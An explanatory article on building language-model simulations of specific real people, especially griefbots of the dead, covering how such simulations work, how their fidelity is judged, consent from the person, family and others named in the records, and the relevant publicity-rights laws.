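# Simulating a Specific Real Person with a Language Model: Values, Voice, Drift and Consent

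## What it means to simulate a particular person

A simulation of a specific person is a language model that someone has set up to answer as one real individual, living or dead, would. That individual is the simulation's target. The simulation is based on what the target has written or said, such as text messages, interviews and survey answers. Fidelity is how closely the simulation's output matches what the target says, or would have said.

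People build simulations for different reasons. Researchers build a digital twin from some of a participant's answers and score it against that participant's other answers. Mourners use griefbots, also called deadbots or generative ghosts, to simulate someone who has died. Startups now build these from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Some people simulate themselves, out of curiosity or to leave something behind.

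### Two early cases

In November 2015 a car killed Roman Mazurenko, a young Belarusian entrepreneur, in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, whose company Luka made a chatbot app, had exchanged thousands of text messages with him. Mazurenko had mild dyslexia and used odd phrases, which made his messages distinctive, as the philosopher Davide Sisto recounts in *Chatting With the Dead*. Kuyda collected more messages from his friends and relatives, removed what was too personal, and fed the rest into a neural network. In 2016 Luka added the bot to its app, where strangers could talk to it too. Many of Mazurenko's friends recognized his turns of phrase and his jokes in the replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Communicating from beyond the grave*. His mother was glad of the bot, but his father found it hard to hear a program use his son's expressions, and its wrong answers made the loss plainer. Kuyda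 called it "a shadow of a person". Strangers began writing to ask for bots of their own, Quartz (2017) reported, and Luka later released Replika, an app whose users spent hours answering questions to build a bot of themselves.

In September 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, made a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, without help from engineers. She had died of liver disease in 2012, at 23. He used Project December, a website where the game designer Jason Rohrer let anyone with a five-dollar account chat with GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. The journalist Jason Fagone told the story in *The Jessica Simulation*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle in 2021. Barbeau took about a minute to pick out a few of Pereira's old messages and an hour to write a paragraph describing her. The first conversation lasted through the night and into the next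 day, with breaks for sleep. Shorter ones followed over several months, and Barbeau rationed them because the site gave each bot a fixed amount of chat time that users could not extend. Pereira's family learned of the simulation only when the newspaper asked Barbeau for an interview.

### How a language model answers as one person

A language model writes a reply by continuing a text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

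A setting called temperature governs the pick. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the software picks token *i* with probability

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. Rohrer illustrated this with a sentence about a hungry person who goes to the kitchen and peels something. At zero, GPT-3 always supplied an apple, and at higher settings it sometimes supplied a grapefruit. He ran Project December at 1.0, so the same starting text led to a different conversation each time, and sometimes to what looked like a different personality.

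The scores come from training, in which developers first teach a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text by many writers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces a model's ability to play characters to this stage, since playing a character amounts to predicting what that character might say. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that this ability arises because writers are fairly consistent, so a model that infers who is speaking can better predict the rest of the text. Further training then makes the helpful Assistant of commercial chatbots the default character. A builder who wants to simulate a particular retired bus driver has to move the model away from both the Assistant and every other retired bus driver. The builder starts with the base model, meaning the general model before anyone adds information about the target.

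Barbeau put a description of Pereira and a few samples of her writing into the prompt. Project December also added each new line of the chat to that prompt, so Barbeau's own messages shaped every later reply alongside Pereira's. A description in a prompt is a request that the model may or may not fulfil. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) therefore distinguishes the prompt for a persona from the model's resulting behaviour.

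Years of messages make an unwieldy prompt, so retrieval software searches the target's records for passages that seem relevant to the current question and gives the model only those. One early griefbot used search alone, without generating any text. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had "Fredbot" made from the letters and other papers of his dead father, Fred, and it replied only in exact quotations (Morris and Brubaker, 2024, *Generative Ghosts*). Its replies were authentic, but it could not answer questions about things Fred had never written about.

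Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers from which it computes its scores. The builder trains the model further on the target's writing or answers, which makes the target's habits more probable even when the prompt contains no sample of them. *IMPersona* (2025), a comparison of ways to imitate individuals in text chat, found that fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones but broke the flow of conversation more often. Builders can combine these methods, and the best system in that comparison used both fine-tuning and a memory of the target's life.

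No method can recover facts missing from a person's records, so the base model fills the gaps with something probable for that sort of person. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent*, a journalist describes letting researchers simulate him. The simulation correctly told him that his family had kept dogs when he was a child, though he had mentioned only his relatives' present dogs and a Colorado childhood full of camping trips. When he asked for an embarrassing memory, it described him losing his balance at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks, which never happened. Both answers were guesses, and the false one read as well as the true one.

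### What a simulation can get right or wrong

Ruth, a retired bus driver, is an invented target. Years ago she lent her brother money that he never repaid, which is a biographical fact. Her view that he is hopeless with money is an opinion. Her values are what she holds important and how she ranks those things when they conflict. Ruth cares about thrift and family, and she puts family first when she has to choose. Her voice is how she expresses herself in words. She uses short sentences, calls everybody "love" and jokes about biscuits. Her spoken voice is the sound of her speech, which a text chat leaves out. An audio simulation could reproduce that sound perfectly while using sentences she would never have composed.

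Now her niece asks the simulation whether to lend money to a brother who has not repaid the last loan.

| Reply | Voice | Values |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh love. Give him the money and hide the good biscuits." | Ruth's | Ruth's |
| "Oh love. Not a penny. And hide the good biscuits." | Ruth's | Wrong |
| "I would suggest lending him the money. Supporting a sibling matters more than being repaid." | Wrong | Ruth's |

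The reply "Not a penny" sounds like Ruth but gives the opposite of her advice. Although the stiff reply could have come from any chatbot, it gives her niece the advice Ruth would have given.

Some simulations of real people have captured the person's voice but misstated their views, and others have done the reverse. The reporter in CNNMoney's *Dead, IRL* gave Kuyda her private conversations and social media accounts, and the resulting bot texted in quick bursts as she did and shared her taste in music. But it gave an account of the meaning of life that was not hers, which she recognised as coming from a joke in a private conversation years before. Pereira's simulation undercut serious remarks with a tongue-out face, as she used to, but told Barbeau that it disliked magic, which she had adored. The Scientific American journalist's simulation had the opposite fault. Its answer to a question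 about God was close to his own, but it never talked like him.

A simulation can get one part of a person's voice right and another wrong. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins, tests word choice and tone separately. One user in its data keeps using the same exclamation, roughly "OMG", which is an example of word choice. Another praises performers in exaggerated bodily terms, saying that beautiful singing makes the user's ears pregnant and that a dancer's long legs cause a nosebleed. This tone stays the same across messages even though the words change.

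People also behave differently depending on who they are with. The Quartz reporter found that his Replika treated a colleague and a friend of several decades the same way, which he never would. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* allows for this variation in its definition of a persona, under which someone may write formally at work and casually to friends as long as their values stay the same. By that definition, a simulation can change its register from one listener to the next and still be faithful, but a change in its values is an error. Real people probably don't separate manner from values so neatly.

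### Three standards of success

The most direct test is to ask the simulation questions that the target has already answered and count how often the two agree. The questions must be held out, meaning that the builder kept the target's answers from the simulation. According to Scientific American, researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind and elsewhere did this with more than 1,000 volunteers. An AI interviewer questioned each volunteer at length, and then the volunteers and their simulations all took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American opinion. The test measures agreement only on the topics in the questions, and multiple-choice answers don't measure voice. It also needs a target who has answered suitable questions, and few dead people have. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told the magazine that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole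 person but seems enough "to gather a sense of your attitudes".

Recognition is a different standard, in which people who know the target talk with the simulation, or read its replies, and decide whether this is the person they know. *Who are you?* (2026) argues that people recognise identity in conversation rather than grade it, and that those closest to the target are the most discerning judges. These judges know things about the target that no questionnaire covers, but they may not use all of that knowledge. Of twelve signals the study coded, most groups of judges relied on four: word choice, habits at the level of single characters, conscientiousness and extraversion. None of the four shows how the target would settle a conflict between thrift and family, so judges might well accept "Not a penny".

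A mourner may want comfort more than either of these things. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, had 16 bereaved people chat with simulations of someone they had lost, and found that they cared more about emotional resonance than factual accuracy. Accuracy can even work against resonance. Mourners' memories of the dead tend to soften, and Morris and Brubaker warn that an accurate simulation might keep reminding them of faults and quarrels they would otherwise let fade.

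How well Barbeau's simulation of Pereira did depends on the standard used. It got some facts of her life wrong, making up three childhood nicknames for her, including "General Skankapop", and referring to her sister as the couple's daughter. Another sister, Amanda, read the transcript and recognised Pereira's texting style and "bubbly personality". Barbeau took comfort from the chats and felt less guilty about surviving Pereira. Even the mistakes reminded him how confused she had been in her last illness. Pereira's mother was glad for him but would not talk to the simulation herself, saying "I know it's not her".

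In notes to a later reprint of *The Simulation of Jessica*, Fagone (2021) allowed that Barbeau might have been unknowingly prompting the bot to say what he wanted to hear. He also saw evidence that it reproduced Jessica Pereira's habits, and he did not decide between the two explanations. The suspicion about Barbeau's influence is hard to dismiss because Project December's prompt included his words as well as Pereira's, so a reply that moved him may have drawn as much on his words as on hers.

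### Design choices for simulations of the dead

Meredith Ringel Morris, of Google DeepMind, and Jed Brubaker, of the University of Colorado Boulder, describe seven dimensions along which these systems differ. They use "generative ghost" only for systems that can produce new content, which excludes Fredbot. Three dimensions are whether the simulation was already in use before the death, whether it has a body or an avatar, and whether it represents a human being or something else, such as a pet. The other four more directly affect what the simulation says and on whose behalf it speaks.

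Provenance means who created or authorised the simulation. People can make their own while alive, and can then test and adjust it. Otherwise the maker may be a relative, an employer, an estate or a stranger, with permission (in a will, for instance) or without it. In January 2024 a fan of the comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008, released a comedy special that used AI to mimic his voice and persona. The fan had no authorisation, and Carlin's daughter was highly distressed.

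A simulation of a dead person can speak as that person, which Morris and Brubaker call "reincarnation", or about them, which they call "representation". Manning and colleagues illustrate the difference with "I love tulips" and "Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip". The tense, the name and any claim to be alive matter as well as the pronouns, and a system can mix them. The journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" from recorded interviews with his dying father. Sisto relates that when Vlahos asked it where it was, it answered in the first person that it supposed it existed on a server in San Francisco. Users may also disregard the distinction. Manning's participants often chatted with the third-person narrator as though it were the person they had lost.

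A simulation may also stay fixed or evolve. Morris and Brubaker imagine parents who simulate a dead child. A fixed version would always talk like a small child, while an evolving one might grow up. A simulation's character and its information can change independently. The simulation of Pereira stayed 23, but when Barbeau told it that her father had died and her sister had had a baby, it replied accordingly. An evolving character is much harder to check, because nobody has a record of what the child would have been like at thirty.

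One person may have several simulations. Someone might want this so that a widow can ask about religious beliefs that colleagues should not hear about. It can also happen because different people each build their own. Fagone told Nieman Storyboard in *The Simulation of Jessica* that Barbeau worried about this before the Chronicle published the story. Barbeau asked him to cut one sentence from the paragraph used to create the bot, because readers might otherwise have typed the paragraph into the website and made their own versions of her.

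## Consent from the person, the family and others in the records

Jessica Pereira had been dead for eight years when Joshua Barbeau simulated her, so he could not ask for her consent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, found no public evidence that she had agreed beforehand. Barbeau had the messages she had sent him and knew her well enough to judge whether the replies sounded like her, but neither fact amounts to her permission.

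A living target can give permission, but this means agreeing to six things: the use of the records, the creation of the simulation, its audience, its purposes, how long it lasts, and later changes to it.

### Six permissions

People who send a message expect the recipient to read it and perhaps keep it. Someone building a simulation uses it to produce sentences the sender never wrote, so permission to keep records does not cover creating a simulation from them. Whoever gives permission for a simulation should also specify how much new speech it may produce. James Vlahos's father and Michael Bommer both willingly helped create simulations of themselves, but Bommer agreed to something much more open-ended. Vlahos's father recorded about twelve hours of interviews, and the Dadbot mostly repeated his own stories, jokes and songs. Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases and many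 autobiographical answers for the company Eternos, whose system composes new replies in his spoken voice.

Bommer welcomed the project, but he could not consent for the people who would use it. His wife was unsure whether she would use the result after his death. If several people will use a simulation, the permission should specify what each of them may hear. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, recommends separate versions for different users so that information does not leak between them, according to NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*. Public release also reaches people who never asked for the simulation. In March 2024, a synthetic video of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans appeared on short-video platforms. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted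 the video removed.

A simulation's purpose can change while its audience stays the same. Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions, died on 24 March 2026, and within weeks independent developers had released simulations based on his books, interviews and speeches. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *His Name, Their Judgment*, analysed 115 posts about them on the social network Xiaohongshu, along with a sample of comments. Some families used the simulations for much the same kind of advice Zhang had given in life. Other posts warned of videos in which an AI Zhang predicted the essay topics of an unpublished examination, although his past advice gives no basis for such predictions. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that approving a reconstruction, approving a task and approving indefinite service are different commitments.

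Later changes to a simulation are the hardest to agree to in advance, because nobody knows what they will be. Commenters pointed out that Zhang's advice would go out of date as admissions rules changed. One developer proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them as Zhang-style training material and continuing to fine-tune the model. The simulation would then give strangers' opinions under Zhang's name. A simulation may also change even if its builder adds nothing. Eternos's system, for example, relies partly on outside language models that their owners can replace.

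Companies seldom explain publicly how they handle any of this. Shi and DiFranzo's *Beloved Afterlives* examined the public pages of 93 products, including memorial sites, pet memorials and general tools for copying a voice or persona. Information about consent or authority was missing, vague or generic for 82 of them. Fifty-three products relied on the uploader's assurance that the represented person had agreed or that the uploader had the right to proceed. Only 14 prominently featured people recording themselves or creating their own replicas before death. One researcher did most of the coding, and the audit could not detect safeguards visible only after login.

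### The donor, the recipient and the person who interacts

Most early writing on the ethics of griefbots considered either the dead or the bereaved. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three roles. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the simulation, even if someone else supplied it without asking them. The data recipient holds that data after the donor's death, usually because the donor sent it to them. The service interactant is the person meant to talk with the simulation. Barbeau was both recipient and interactant, but these are often different people.

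The paper explores these roles through three invented services, so its evidence consists of plausible stories, not observations of users. In one, Bianca uploads her late grandmother Laura's messages to an app that is free if she accepts advertising. She is making carbonara from Laura's recipe when the simulation advises her to order a portion from a delivery company instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother, and finds that she can delete her own account but not the simulation. In another, a dying mother spends months preparing a simulation for her eight-year-old son. It later confuses him by describing how they will soon meet in person. Both parents had agreed to everything. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that only adults use such services.

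The last story concerns Henry, who secretly makes a simulation of himself while in palliative care and names his adult children as its users. After the funeral, his son ignores the invitation and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the simulation. His daughter tries it, finds it draining and asks the company to switch it off. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years. Henry, the donor, had clearly consented, but nobody had asked his children, the interactants. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose a principle of mutual consent, under which companies should promote consent from donors and also get explicit agreement from the people meant to use a simulation before introducing them to it.

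For donors who are already dead, the proposal is much weaker. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi had suggested banning simulations of dead relatives and friends who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think this unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would have the software ask the recipient questions, such as whether the donor ever spoke about how they would like to be remembered. These questions may make a careful person pause, but they leave the decision with whoever most wants the simulation. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) credits Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska with requiring the next of kin's permission where the donor gave none, but their paper contains no such requirement, so it offers no way to settle a disagreement within a family.

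### Four positions on the dead

Consider such a quarrel. Peter has died, and his widow, Nora, wants to simulate him from eleven years of text messages. He never mentioned the idea. His sister, Joan, opposes it. (All three are invented.)

On one view, people have interests that survive their death. Suppose a friend had told Peter of a plan to publish his private letters the day after his funeral. Peter would have objected, and pointing out that he would not be there to feel embarrassed would not have answered him, because he wanted the letters to stay private whether or not he would know. Lawyers who write about post-mortem privacy extend this concern to a person's reputation, secrets and memory. The classic objection, from Epicurus, is that nothing can be bad for the dead because they no longer exist. Defenders reply that the person wronged is Peter as he was when alive, and that others can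 still honour or defeat his wishes about the future, just as they can keep or break a promise to a dying man.

If that is right, Peter's wishes should decide the matter, but he left no instructions. Nora's grief and Joan's disapproval aren't evidence of what he wanted, though each of them could look for some. Joan might recall that he burned his old letters, or Nora might recall that he spent a summer recording stories for their grandchildren. Without evidence of this kind, they need a default, which this view doesn't provide.

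Others would give the decision to the family. Families already decide where to bury the dead and what to put on the headstone. They usually know the person better than any official or company does, and they live with the consequences. In the Qiao case, it seems right that his father's objection should count against strangers, although nobody had asked Qiao himself. The case of Nora and Joan is harder because both are family. A rule that put spouses first would favour Nora, but such rules usually exist because somebody must deal with the house and the bank, which is quite different from composing new sentences in Peter's name. A veto for every relative would let a cousin who barely knew him stop his widow. Shi and DiFranzo suggest a compromise: affected people could ask for notice, review, correction or the removal of particular material without each having an equal veto. Joan could then insist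 on changes, but she could not block the simulation just by objecting.

A stricter position is that the dead deserve respect whatever they wanted. Öhman and Floridi compare a person's digital remains to a corpse, which museums must treat with dignity and nobody may use solely as a means to profit. Even if Laura had cheerfully signed away her messages, something would be wrong with using a simulation of her to sell takeaway food to her granddaughter. Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* describes a study of more than 50 cases that uses the term "spectral labor" for putting the dead to work for emotional, political or commercial ends. Several commenters on Zhang's simulations had the same reaction, and one contrasted being buried with being kept at work.

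Critics answer that dignity is too vague to settle practical questions, but it does rule out some options for Nora, including the free version with advertisements and any service that would keep the simulation of Peter running after she stopped using it. It is less clear whether dignity rules out a private chat. She would be using his words for her own comfort, but she would also be doing that if she reread them, and most people would consider rereading them an act of love.

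The case for the mourner's freedom to remember rests mainly on that comparison. The bereaved talk to photographs and imagine what the dead would have said, and nobody thinks they need permission. Rebecca Nolan, whose father died when she was 14, used to tell him about her life in her head and imagine his replies (Beauchemin, 2026, *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'*). Peter sent his messages to Nora, and she will hear his voice in them whatever Joan thinks. Outsiders also have little basis for forbidding a simulation for Nora's own good. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, argue that whether griefbots help or harm mourning depends on the conditions of use.

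But an imagined conversation stays in one person's head, while a simulation runs on a company's computers, under that company's terms, and produces text that other people can read. Nolan's own experience also weakens the comparison. Fifteen years after her father died, she trained a bot on recordings he had made, and she now feels that he has been taken out of her and put inside a computer. She says she has lost the inner conversation. The freedom to remember gives Nora a strong claim to a private simulation, despite its risks, but a weak claim to play Peter's voice at a family party.

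The scale of what Joan wants therefore matters a good deal. *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* (2026) similarly concludes from its interviews and discussions that governance should be proportionate to a simulation's purpose and use. A text chat that only Joan can open, with no advertising and an easy way to stop, seems defensible unless she has evidence that Peter would have hated it. Each step beyond that, such as adding his spoken voice or inviting the grandchildren, needs better evidence that he would have agreed.

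### What default people prefer

Many people would be less generous to Nora. In August 2023, 222 American adults recruited from online panels read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends are considering a company's service that would recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, audio and images she left. They do not know what she would have thought. Respondents rated how socially acceptable this was on a five-point scale, then rated it again assuming that Catherine's parents had agreed. Finally, a random half read that Catherine had left a wish agreeing to such a use, and the others read that she had left one refusing it.

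| What respondents knew | Unacceptable | Neutral | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wish was unknown | 76.6% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Her wish was unknown, but her parents agreed | 56.8% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| Catherine had agreed | 25.4% | 16.7% | 57.9% |
| Catherine had refused | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

People found the simulation more acceptable, by 2.1 points on the five-point scale, when they learned that Catherine had agreed than when they learned that she had refused. The difference was 2.6 points among those who had at first called the idea unacceptable, so many of them apparently objected more to the missing permission than to the simulation. The parents' agreement also made the simulation more acceptable, but by far less than Catherine's did. About a quarter still found it unacceptable after learning that Catherine had agreed. This fits the view that respect for the dead sets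 limits that consent cannot remove, though they may have had other reasons.

When respondents imagined being Catherine, 58.6% would have disagreed with their friends' plan and 27.9% would have agreed. When they imagined being her parents, only 16.7% would have agreed.

These answers bear on the choice between two default rules. Under an opt-in rule, nobody may simulate a dead person who left no consent. Under an opt-out rule, anybody may unless the person left a refusal. Let *b* be the benefit that someone expects from being simulated, negative if they dislike the prospect, and let *F* be the cumulative distribution of *b* across the population. Let *r* be the benefit to relatives and friends, and *e* the effort of recording a wish. Under opt-in, only people with *b* > *e* will bother to say yes. Under opt-out, only people with *b* < −*e* will bother to say no. Total welfare under opt-in,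 minus total welfare under opt-out, is

−∫₋ₑᵉ (*b* + *r*) d*F*(*b*) + *e*[*F*(−*e*) − (1 − *F*(*e*))].

The part in square brackets is the share of people who would record a refusal minus the share who would record consent. If everyone surveyed who had a view recorded it, opt-in would need about 28 statements per 100 people and opt-out about 59, so opt-in takes less effort. The integral covers people who don't care enough to record anything. Their survivors could simulate them only under opt-out.

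The result depends on *r*. The argument for opt-in assumes that relatives gain little from simulating someone who did not want it. This is plausible where the dead person would have refused, but the people in the integral are nearly indifferent, and Peter may have been one of them. If widows like Nora gain a great deal, opt-out could be better. The survey did not measure these gains. It also described friends and an android rather than a widow's text chat, which respondents might have judged more kindly. Still, opt-in is the better starting point on this evidence, because an unwanted simulation was twice as common a complaint as the reverse.

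More recent polls also find reluctance, with differences by age. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports a survey by the Canadian estate-planning company Willful, in which 76 per cent of Ontarians would not want their partner turned into a chatbot and 6 per cent would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* reports a survey of 3,000 people by the company EduBrain, in which a third of millennials, a quarter of Generation Z and a tenth of Generation X wanted to preserve themselves with AI. Slightly more of Generation Z (27 per cent) wanted to preserve their relatives, some of whom presumably belong to Generation X, the least keen of the three groups.

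Many people die without planning their digital legacy, so a default will apply to them. In a University of Manitoba project described in BC FIPA's *U of M researchers studying digital legacy planning before death*, only 40 per cent of respondents had done any such planning, even counting those who had just written down a list of passwords with instructions.

### Living targets

Living people can object to being simulated only if they know that the simulation exists. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) warns that developers often build clones of living people from large personal datasets without explicit authorisation. Workplaces hold plenty of suitable material. One of the Xiaohongshu posts about Zhang imagined former colleagues using a departed employee's messages and documents to build a simulation that would keep writing code and answering questions. The post asked who would be responsible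 for the simulation's mistakes. The employee in this scenario wrote the messages for work and agreed, at most, to let the employer keep them.

A person who willingly agrees to be cloned can still be harmed by the clone. Lee and colleagues studied people's fears about AI clones in 2023 and named three kinds of risk in their title. "Doppelganger-phobia" is the fear that others could use a double to exploit or displace the original. "Identity fragmentation" is a threat to the sense of being one particular person. "Living memories" concerns clones of people one already knows, which may misrepresent them or invite too much attachment. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a paper on chatbots that imitate their own user for mental health support, discusses the first two. It warns that strangers could get access to a clone and that a clone could harm the user's individuality, perhaps especially in adolescents.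 The choice of audience and the right to withdraw therefore matter at least as much as the original consent.

Promising to honor a withdrawal of consent is easier than carrying it out. A builder can delete a prompt and a searchable store of messages in minutes. But fine-tuning spreads the influence of the messages across the model's weights, so the builder has to discard the fine-tuned model and, if the target wants to keep a reduced version, train a new one without the withdrawn material. Nobody can take back what the simulation has already told people who saved the conversation. The source files also need attention, because *Identity from the Outside* (2026) counts detailed biographical collections among the most identifying data.

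### Other people in the messages

Three years before he died, Peter wrote to his wife, Nora, over several weeks about his sister Joan's divorce, and his messages included things Joan had told him in confidence. Joan may be unable to speak for Peter, but she can object to the use of private information about herself. This is probably her strongest ground for objecting, and it would hold even if Peter had signed a form agreeing to everything.

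Every message archive includes information about people other than the person being simulated, and they may not have consented to its use. Leaving out the messages they wrote removes only some of this information, since a message like "I'm so sorry about the scan" can reveal a good deal about its recipient. Asking everyone for consent is seldom possible, as one person's ten-year archive involved 2,949 correspondents. Heavy cutting also makes the simulation less faithful, because a reply such as "absolutely not, and tell him I said so" is useless without the message it answered.

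A builder can usually find the few people who account for most of an archive and ask for their consent. For the others, the builder can remove names, details about health and money, and anything told in confidence, and keep the ordinary chat that carries most of the target's voice. Limiting who can use the simulation reduces the remaining privacy risk, since Nora already knows about Joan's divorce but the grandchildren don't.

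People who find themselves in a simulation also need a way to complain. In the *Beloved Afterlives* audit, 52 of the 93 products offered only a generic reporting process, 12 offered only an email address and 18 had no visible way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of two people who shared a dog that has died. One uploads photographs and generates messages from the dog, while the other likes the photographs but cannot bear the messages. None of the 17 pet memorial products explained what would happen in such a case. Shi and DiFranzo recommend keeping shared material separate from generated speech, so that the second owner could object to the messages without losing the photographs. The same separation would let Joan ask for her divorce to be removed while Nora keeps her husband's jokes.

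### A consent record

Ruth, the retired bus driver, is alive and has agreed to let her niece commission a simulation of her. Together they fill in a record that lists each permission and who may change it. In a similar record for Peter, many of the entries would be unknown. Nora should mark them "unknown" instead of guessing, and add any evidence of what he wanted.

| Permission | Decision on 12 October 2026 | Who may change it |
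|---|---|---|
| Records | Ruth's texts to her niece and to two friends from the depot since 2015, and six recorded interviews. No medical letters. | Ruth. Nobody may add records after her death. |
| Other people in the records | Both friends and the niece agree to the use of their messages. Ruth's brother refuses, so the builder removes every passage about him. | Each person, for material about themselves. |
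| Creation | A text simulation that may write new sentences as Ruth. Each chat opens with a notice that it is a simulation. No spoken voice. | Ruth only. |
| Audience | The niece, and her children once they are 18. Each must agree before the first chat. | Ruth. After her death the niece may remove people but not add them. |
| Purposes | Family stories, company and everyday advice. No advertising, no statements about Ruth's will, and no messages to anyone who has not opened the chat. | Ruth only. |
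| Length of life | Five years after Ruth's death, then the builder closes it. | Ruth. After her death the niece may shorten the period but not extend it. |
| Later changes | The builder may replace the base model if the niece and one of the friends approve a set of sample replies. Nobody may give the simulation opinions on events after Ruth's death. | Ruth only. |
| Withdrawal | Ruth may withdraw any permission without giving a reason. Within 30 days the builder deletes the affected records and any model trained on them. | Ruth only. |

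Because the brother refused, the builder must leave out the loan he never repaid, which is one of the best examples of how Ruth ranks family against thrift. If her niece asks whether to lend money to her own brother, the simulation will have to answer from whatever else Ruth has said about money and family. If the niece asks about Ruth's brother, the simulation should reply that it has no information instead of guessing, and the builder will need to test that it does so.

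## What the law permits and who controls what the simulation says

Ruth's consent record binds only the people who signed it. If a stranger built a second simulation of her, she would have to rely on the general law. Most statutes about AI copies of people extend the right of publicity, an American doctrine that lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance. Legislators drafted these statutes largely with actors and singers in mind. Where the statutes protect a "voice", the word refers to a spoken voice.

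| Law | Whom it protects | Term after death | Who may consent | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Dead people whose name or likeness had commercial value | 70 years | Whoever the person chose, otherwise close family | News, comment, scholarship, satire, parody, documentary and biography |
| New York | The same, if they lived in the state. The rule on replicas covers performers only. | 40 years | Whoever the person chose, otherwise close family | News, parody, criticism, documentary, docudrama and biography |
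| Tennessee | Everyone, living or dead | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | The person, then the executor or heirs | News, comment, scholarship, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| NO FAKES (federal bill) | Everyone, living or dead | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | The person, then the heirs or whoever else holds the right | News, commentary, scholarship, satire, parody, documentary and biography |
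| Denmark (draft) | Everyone, including foreigners | 50 years | The person imitated | Caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism |

### American statutes

Under the California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024), anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated representation of someone's spoken voice or appearance. A biographical film may use a replica without consent, even if it partly fictionalises the person's life, unless its makers intend viewers to mistake the film for an authentic recording and viewers do.

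If the dead person chose nobody to hold the rights, California law divides them among the family. A surviving spouse takes everything if there are no children or grandchildren, and half if there are. Decisions need the agreement of people holding more than half of the rights. Nora and Peter have grandchildren, so Nora would hold exactly half and would need a descendant to agree. Peter's sister, Joan, would have no say. But the statute would apply to Peter only if his name or likeness had commercial value when he died, or because he died, and few retired people meet that test.

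New York once let a film-maker use a replica of a dead performer if the credits carried a conspicuous notice that nobody had authorised it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that exemption. Someone who knowingly uses an unauthorised replica in a recording, an audiovisual work or a live musical performance is now liable for at least $2,000, plus any profits. The change took effect on 11 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI generated performers in advertising*.

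Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), usually called the ELVIS Act, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, whether or not their name is worth money. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024) shows that the state's definition of an individual includes the dead. The act also allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authority. Commercial use keeps the right in force, so Elvis Presley's heirs could hold it indefinitely, but an ordinary family's right would probably lapse after twelve years.

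There is still no federal equivalent. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES bill on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

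The substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) regulates consent more carefully than the state laws do. A living person could license a replica for no more than ten years at a time, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. They could not sign away the right itself while alive, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time if they showed that they had recently put the person's voice or likeness to authorised public use. Labelling a replica as AI-made or unauthorised would not be a defence.

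The bill would make people liable only if they make a replica available to the public, or offer the public a product designed mainly to replicate a specific person without authority. A widow who privately listened to a copy of her husband's voice would not be liable.

### Europe and its gap for the dead

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to protect everyone's appearance and spoken voice through copyright law. The draft would ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics without that person's consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, according to Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self*. The exemption for satire would not cover misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or essential interests. The draft set 1 July 2026 as its starting date, but it was still a proposal a month earlier, when the European Commission's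 *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) described it. Cyprus adopted a similar right, covering physical characteristics and performances, in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

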